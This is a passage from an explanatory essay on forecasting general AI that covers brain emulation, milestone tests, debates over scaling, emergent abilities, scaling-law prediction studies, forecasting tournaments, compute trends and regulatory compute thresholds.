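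Brain emulation made more measurable progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field 17 years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The field's basic product is the connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers had complete connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

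A connectome is not enough to simulate a brain. It shows which neurons connect, but little about how each one responds to a signal or how learning changes the connections. Nobody can yet infer these things from structure alone, so scientists also need recordings of living neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm.

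In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. The model has 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The connections never change, so the fly can't form memories and would fail the kind of memory test Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for an emulated snail.

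In September the Janelia Research Campus and Google published a map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it for a general audience in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. News accounts differ on the number of connections, from about 125 million (IlSoftware.it, *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*) to more than 300 million (The New Indian Express, *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*). Within days a developer had connected a simulation of the network to the video game *Doom*. This was less of a milestone than it sounds, because the developer decided which cells would control turning, moving and shooting, as IlSoftware.it explains.

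Sandberg and Bostrom expected the least warning of brain emulation if good models of neurons arrived after computers were already fast enough, and the field is now close to that case. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 0.1 petaFLOP per second (10^14 operations), which a single modern AI chip can supply. The model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds. Memory and the links between chips therefore still limit large simulations, but the bigger obstacle is the lack of data about how neurons behave. Scanning a whole mammal brain also remains a huge project, so an emulated person does not look imminent.

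Brain emulation gave no warning of capable AI because capable AI came first. AI then helped researchers map brains. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, partly because AI software now traces the cells. An expert who drew an arrow from brain emulation to general AI on a map like Cremer and Whittlestone's would have had some reason to add another from general AI to brain emulation.

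### Why people changed their minds about the tests

Levesque chose pronouns as a test because he thought that a machine would need common sense to resolve them, and that researchers would have to understand common sense before they could give it to a machine. Most of the milestones worked like this. Passing a test was meant to show that researchers had understood something, and it was good evidence of that only if the understanding was the easiest way to pass. Scaling let machines pass without any theory behind them. Observers could conclude that general AI was closer than they had thought or that the test was easier, and they mostly concluded that the test was easier.

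Yudkowsky's argument about overestimated tasks gives a reason to expect this. If the first tasks machines manage tend to be ones that were easier than people thought, early successes will usually disappoint people who look closely at how the machines did them, even if everyone judged the tasks honestly.

The opposing complaint is that critics stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. A calculation shows when this complaint is fair. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI is close and, whether or not it is, a 10% chance that a certain test has a shortcut. A machine will pass the test if general AI is close, and otherwise only if there is a shortcut.

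| What the observer learns | Chance that general AI is close | Chance that the test has a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10% |
| A machine has passed | 71% | 36% |
| Researchers then prove there was a shortcut | 20% | 100% |

A pass should make her take both possibilities more seriously. If somebody then finds the shortcut, she can return to 20%, because the pass was not evidence about the date. But if she assumes there was a shortcut only because a machine passed, she ignores a real warning.

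The critics had separate evidence about the early Winograd systems: word association could solve some of the sentences, and scores fell under stricter conditions. There was also some evidence about the Turing test. Jones and Bergen's judges also mistook ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, for the human 23% of the time, so five minutes of chat is not a demanding standard.

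Treating every milestone this way is harder to justify, because the same method passed so many of them. Deep Blue's program could only play chess, but a single language model can resolve pronouns, hold a conversation, write software and discuss a diagnosis. Critics can still attribute all of these abilities to one shortcut, a vast quantity of human text, but a shortcut that works on most intellectual tasks starts to look like a way to build general AI. Christiano raised that possibility in 2016.

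### Is another idea needed?

Many prominent researchers still think so. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Respondents may have disagreed about whether the new reasoning models counted as a current approach, and their answers predate the achievements of 2026. Still, the survey shows that in early 2025 most of those surveyed had not accepted scaling as a complete explanation.

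The sceptics disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, thinks that machines need world models. These predict how the physical world will change and what an action will do to it. He argues that text provides too little information for this. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. His designs predict an abstract summary of the next scene and ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf. A machine would then plan by searching for actions whose predicted results meet its goal.

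LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without practice. He could accept a robot that learned this quickly as a sign of general AI. Waymo's record counts for little by this standard, because its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver and still misread roadworks. A teenager averaging 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours.

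Sutton's position surprised people who had read *The Bitter Lesson* as a defence of language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end. He argued that they learn what people would say, when they should learn the results of their own actions. On this view, training on human text is one more way to build in human knowledge, and more general methods will eventually overtake it. He wants an agent that pursues goals and keeps learning from everything it does, with no separate training phase. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He would therefore look for animal-like learning, rather than examination results, as a sign of progress.

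Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped start the scaling era. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025, and that he expected the field to return to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. His main evidence was that models generalise far worse than people. A model can excel at programming contests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared such a model to a student who has practised contest problems for 10,000 hours, and who may have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

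Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, takes a position nearer the middle. In early 2026 he gave about an even chance of general AI by 2030, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He thought scaling would be at least a key component, and one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. He listed continual learning, better long-term planning and more consistent performance among the gaps. One of his proposed tests is whether an AI that knew only the physics available to Einstein could come up with general relativity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closer to this than anything that existed when the AAAI ran its survey, but it answered a question that a person had asked in 1859, while Einstein had to find the question as well as answer it.

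Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a separate barrier. He said models start with far more knowledge than any new employee and can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days to read. If broad training and long inputs are enough for most jobs, a machine may not need to change its parameters while it works. He thought it very likely that AI would match a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his hunch was one to three. He would count AI's steady spread through software engineering, from writing most of the code to doing the whole job, as evidence.

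Patel objected in a June 2025 essay that people are useful at work mostly because they build up context, notice their own failures and improve with practice. He compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. No set of notes would produce a good player. Amodei was right if models start to improve over months in one job because their developers made the inputs longer and the notes better, but the sceptics were right if those methods level off and a new learning algorithm succeeds.

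Continual learning is the missing milestone that people name most often. It is useful as a warning sign because people can recognise the ability without agreeing on a theory, and customers would notice a system that needed less correction every week. But people will still be able to dispute whether it has been reached, as with the other milestones. A company could retrain its model every night on the day's work and call the result continual learning, and critics could reply that this was only more scaling.

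### If one missing idea completed the set

If the sceptics are right that an idea is missing, general AI can't arrive yet, but there may be less warning when it does. The first atomic bomb came more than six years after the discovery of fission, partly because the United States had to build factories to separate uranium and make plutonium. If someone found the idea that completes today's AI systems, the data centres, the trained models and about a billion customers would already be there.

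Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning methods might work in machines, holds the most alarming version. In a June 2025 series called *Foom & Doom*, he argued that language models will not lead to superintelligence but that a different, more brain-like method eventually will. He expects this method to have a fairly simple core and to need surprisingly little compute. He thinks that once it does anything that looks impressive, getting well beyond human ability might take between zero and 30 more person-years of work. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months. Until it looks impressive, the method might seem like one more academic idea that performs worse than language models, so hardly anyone would be watching it.

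Patel also expected a sharp change, but for a different reason. If copies of one model could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned, the model would soon know more trades than any person, even without further improvements to the algorithm. He thought early versions would more likely work badly and improve in public, giving people some time to react. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

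The last stage of progress was quick for some of the other milestones and slow for others. Winograd scores rose from 72.5% to 90.1% in six months. Driverless cars were carrying the public by 2020 but still had trouble with traffic cones in 2026. The difference seems to be that the Winograd researchers had a fixed set of questions, while a car meets new situations every day and a mistake can kill someone. Continual learning on a computer might spread as quickly as reasoning models did, when DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI within months. It would probably take longer in hospitals or on roads.

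The idea that sceptics say is missing could also serve as a warning only if it were visible. When Patel asked Sutskever what a better way to generalise might look like, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that researchers no longer discuss all their machine-learning ideas freely and this was one they kept back.

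## Can the abilities that come with scale be foreseen?

Developers can forecast a larger model's average error quite accurately. They can often forecast its score on a particular test too, if smaller models already get some of the answers right. Abilities that no existing model shows are much harder to predict, and they are the ones people would most like to be warned about. People who forecast AI test scores have usually guessed too low.

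### Why a smooth average can hide sudden changes

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over many tokens, and any single skill affects only a few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a model improves from guessing among 1,000 possible answers to always being right. Its loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.00007, which is too small to notice on a graph.

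Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its performance on a specific task, just as a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Their clearest example was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have seen almost no progress across several orders of magnitude in size, and would have had little reason to expect the later improvement.

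An ability can also go unnoticed after training until somebody prompts the model for it. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found they could get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues thought it was awkward for safety that a model's loss is predictable while its abilities are not. Predictable loss makes a larger model a fairly low-risk investment, so companies build it without knowing which abilities it will have.

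Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called them emergent abilities. One case was Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

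Some techniques also work only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem helped only above roughly 10^23 FLOP of training compute. A researcher who tried this on a small model would have had good evidence that it did not help.

### Is the jump in the model or in the marking?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and researchers give no credit for a partly correct answer. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^20.

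| Accuracy on each token | Average number of mistakes in 20 tokens | Answers that are entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The gain from 0.80 to 0.90 is about as large as the gain from 0.90 to 0.99, but the examiner sees the score rise by 11 percentage points in the first case and by 70 in the second. If the only models available are at 0.80 and 0.99, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

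Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in another way. Suppose a model picks whichever of four options it considers most probable. If it gives the right option 24% and splits the rest equally among the three wrong ones, each wrong option gets slightly more than 24%, so the model answers incorrectly and scores zero. If the right option's probability rises by just two percentage points, to 26%, the model picks it and scores one.

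To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong. They also wrote more test questions, because a short test can miss a weak ability. A model that gets one question in 1,000 right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance.

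"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses a formula to predict how often a model gets a whole answer right from how often it gets each token right. The formula is only approximate, since a model's mistakes are not really independent, but it matched the arithmetic results fairly well. The paper then examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods. A harsh enough scoring method also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

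Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. The multiple-choice argument answers only part of that objection. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which should have removed the effect, but they still found jumps on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

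Another reply is practical. People usually care about the whole task, so the jump in usefulness is real even if accuracy on each step rises smoothly. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. A company may have no use for a system that succeeds 12% of the time but many uses for one that succeeds 82% of the time.

The metric argument is still encouraging for forecasting, because it suggests that someone who measured the right quantity could have seen the jump coming. But the forecast has to be very precise. If a forecaster expects 0.97 accuracy per token and the model reaches 0.99, the predicted success rate on a 20-token answer is 54% and the actual rate is 82%. On a 200-token answer, the same error means predicting 0.2% when the actual rate is 13%. Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they can correct their mistakes, while this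 calculation treats every mistake as final.

### Predicting a large model from smaller ones

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecast while developing GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to the results of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

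OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, using models with at most one thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Instead of averaging the success rates directly, it averaged their logarithms, which followed this formula:

−(average of log success rate) = α / C^k

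C is the training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This worked because the small models already had some programming ability to measure. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so every small model must solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI could therefore use this method to predict how weak programming ability would improve, but not when a model with none would start to acquire it.

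Even when performance followed a visible trend, the next model could break it. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI listed performance on this test among the abilities that remained hard to predict, and hoped that developers would routinely register forecasts before training large models.

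Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which existing models still perform at about chance. They used finetuning, or training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A finetuned model begins to succeed at a task at a higher loss, and therefore with less pretraining, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. The more finetuning examples it gets, the earlier this happens. Snell and colleagues finetuned 3-billion-parameter models on different amounts of data, measured how the loss at which they began to succeed changed, and extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

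The method predicted the start of an ability from models with somewhat less compute than the first model to show it:

| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked, in compute | Equivalent time if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic subjects | 4.3 times | About 13 months |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times | About 12 months |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times | About 7 months |
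| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | About 6 months |

The growth rate in the last column is only an illustration. At that rate, the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast would correspond to about five years. The difference shows how much notice is lost when nobody can yet measure the ability directly.

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared. That margin is generous, although many of their predictions were much closer. They also applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 models, which solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, a harder test. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They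 had no model of that size to check the prediction against.

Comparing models that other people have already trained costs less than training new ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The scores rose and fell together so closely that one number per model, a rough measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97%.

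They used these numbers to predict performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With this many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and accurately predicted how stronger ones would perform. They published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well. In another test, they used only weaker models to predict GPT-4's score on tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

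These results mostly predict one ability from others. When Ruan and colleagues tried to predict the same tasks from training compute alone, the forecasts were much worse, because some developers get far more ability from their compute than others. A forecaster using the better method has to know how the future model will score on ordinary tests. It also helps if a few existing models do slightly better than chance on the task.

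### Where these predictions break down

Researchers have since studied how often such forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse as models grew, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern.

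Small choices in the experiment also mattered. Ten of the tests also appeared in another study, and three of them followed noticeably different trends there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues warned that a predictable trend in one setting does not guarantee one in another, though they said better measurement might solve the problem.

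Two later papers support that hope. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that scores on several popular tests follow a simple formula based on training compute, if developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the formula with a neural network, trained on the past scores and losses of public models to predict later scores. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

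But a forecasting method can do well on familiar tests and still be little help in predicting the abilities people worry about. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried the earlier approaches on hard reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

Part of the disagreement is about whether loss determines ability. If two models with the same loss always had the same abilities, a forecaster would only have to learn which abilities go with which loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that this is true when the models have the same training data, even if their size and design differ. Other studies have found models with nearly identical loss and quite different abilities. Both findings could be right, because developers constantly change their training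 data. A forecaster who assumes fixed data leaves out what may be one of the largest sources of recent progress.

The same October 2026 paper shows how easily researchers can miss a trend in small models. Before training, developers must choose settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were unusually sensitive to these choices, so some earlier failures may reflect poor tuning. Even after careful tuning, small errors grew when the researchers extended the results to larger models.

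Training methods also improve after a forecaster has drawn the curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of public models to estimate the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They drew each curve so that 98% of models fell below it, then checked whether the same was true of later models. On four of six tests, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve without using more compute.

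According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference arises because models that have only learned to predict text already score close to the limit on tests of knowledge, so further training adds little. In mathematics and following instructions, these models start well below the limit, and reinforcement learning and other later training account for much more of the final ability. A curve based on pretraining compute can't anticipate better methods for that later training. The four stable tests also provide only modest support for long-range forecasting, because the main comparisons covered successive periods of about three months and stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had already used.

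### How human forecasters did

Human forecasters can, in principle, take new methods into account. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI would have achieved on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%.

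| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they were so optimistic. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% three years early. It was a large language model with extra training on mathematical text. It attempted each problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer.

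Google released the result on the last day that counted. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters' error would have looked much smaller, but they would still have been wrong about the date by three years. They did overestimate progress on the altered images, where the task was to make a system harder to fool.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 by listing possible improvements, such as bigger models and more training on mathematics, and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that he slightly overestimated progress on MATH, which reached 69.6%, and underestimated it on MMLU. Both results were well within his expected range. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Estimating the effect of each improvement seems to have helped, although Steinhardt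 forgot that bigger models would also train on more data.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or climate change. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute later scored the questions whose answers were known, and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The AI questions went badly for both groups:

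| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The contest gives the world's best secondary-school students six very hard problems, each requiring a full written proof. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. After Minerva, forecasters on Metaculus had shortened their expected wait for an AI gold medal from ten years to seven, but it took only three. AFP reported in July 2026 that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's problems.

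Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a low probability doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. The four misses are also related, because all the results depended on progress in language models, and someone who underestimated that would probably miss all four. Still, the superforecasters gave the observed outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, which suggests that both groups misjudged how fast the field was moving.

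### Did the errors mostly run one way?

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores, by wide margins on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad. Their overestimates were generally smaller. But participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some other technologies. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, and participants expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

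A later survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, was less one-sided. It scored 421 people's predictions of where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
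| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

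The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench. FrontierMath was somewhat easier to forecast because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. They overestimated public concern about AI and progress on software problems, but greatly underestimated revenue.

These people were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even so, they underestimated several measures, which is fairly strong evidence that progress was fast. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little training.

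Other evidence is mixed. A review by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasts about AI were slightly better than chance, with no clear pattern behind the largest errors. Most of those questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the most famous earlier errors were overestimates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. So it would be a mistake to adjust every AI forecast toward faster progress.

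In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The combined forecast was considerably more accurate than individual ones, but still no better than extending the trend. In the 2025 survey, some of those who underestimated progress on Cybench had argued that the test was hard instead of looking at how quickly scores were rising. Extending the trend would not have predicted the result on MATH, though, because a single system raised the best score from about 7% to 50%.

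## What can compute and benchmark trends tell us about how close general AI is?

Training compute, benchmark scores and the length of the tasks that AI can complete have all grown fairly steadily, so forecasters can extend these trends a year or two ahead with some confidence. But nobody knows what level on any of these measures would correspond to general AI. People who rely on the trends therefore see the risk grow from year to year, with no single event to warn them as a scientific breakthrough was supposed to.

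### A risk that grows without an event

Suppose that scaling will eventually produce general AI, and that the compute required is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten factors of ten. Developers might need only slightly more than they use today, or ten billion times as much. Suppose also that effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

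Each year then covers one of the ten factors, and the chance that general AI arrives in the first year is 10%. If it hasn't arrived after five years, five factors remain and the chance for the next year is 20%. If it hasn't arrived after eight years, two remain and the chance is 50%. The expected wait falls from five years at the start to two and a half years after year five and one year after year eight.

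In the earlier example, where each insight had a one-in-three chance of being the last, the expected wait stayed the same however many insights had already arrived. Here, each year without general AI shortens the expected wait by six months. But a year with a 10% risk looks the same as a year with a 20% risk. Companies build larger data centres and release better models in both, so someone waiting for a clear sign would not see one before general AI arrived.

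These figures depend heavily on the assumption that scaling works in the end. Many researchers doubt it, and the yearly risk looks quite different to someone who shares their doubts:

| Years without general AI | Chance for the next year if scaling is certain to work | If there is a one-in-five chance that it never works | If there is an even chance that it never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
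| 5 | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| 8 | 50% | 22% | 8% |

The risk barely rises in the last column because each year without general AI is also evidence that a necessary idea is missing. Someone who started out 50% confident that scaling would not be enough would be 83% confident after eight such years.

The result also depends on how fast effective compute grows. The example assumes tenfold growth a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that matches the low end of Epoch AI's range for better algorithms and data, which is twofold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithms and data is tenfold a year. Effective compute would then grow fiftyfold a year, which would put the first year's risk at 17% and use up all ten factors of ten in about six years.

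There is also no good reason to spread the probability evenly. If half of it lay in the first three factors, the yearly risk would rise from 17% to 25% by the third year and then fall to 14%. A quiet period can be reassuring once developers have passed the amounts of compute that seemed most likely to be enough.

### What people can see of compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well over a thousand times as much as GPT-3. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Josh You notes in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling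 every 9 months* that it grew faster during a surge in 2023.

The compute used in training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer, and Epoch AI finds that the length of leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. It expects runs to stop lengthening at about nine months, because chips and algorithms improve during a long run and at some point a company does better by starting later with better ones. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a plausible range of 2025 to 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers compensated, which they could do by buying more chips or spreading a run over several data centres.

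Forecasters can discuss a slowdown like this before it happens because so much of compute is physical. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and a chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI tracks construction at the biggest sites using satellite photographs and planning documents. It also tracks where chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. None of the conceptual signposts gave such good information about what would be possible two years later. But outsiders can't tell from a building whether its owner is training one large model, running hundreds of experiments or answering customers' questions.

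Governments use training compute in laws because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^26 FLOP is enough for about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

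| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this | Duties began in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | The developer had to report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
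| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | The developer has to publish safety information | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |

Lawmakers chose these numbers to single out the largest models. Nobody had found that a particular dangerous ability begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly, since at fivefold annual growth the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's.

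### Why the same compute can give different abilities

Better algorithms are the oldest reason that a compute limit can miss capable systems. In a chess example from MIRI's 2013 analysis, Deep Blue performed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Six years later, Deep Junior played at champion level with 15 billion, a hundredth as many. A limit set just below Deep Blue's speed would have missed Deep Junior. If Epoch AI's best guess about the pace of algorithmic progress in language models is right, a developer could match this year's 10^26-FLOP model next year with 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold.

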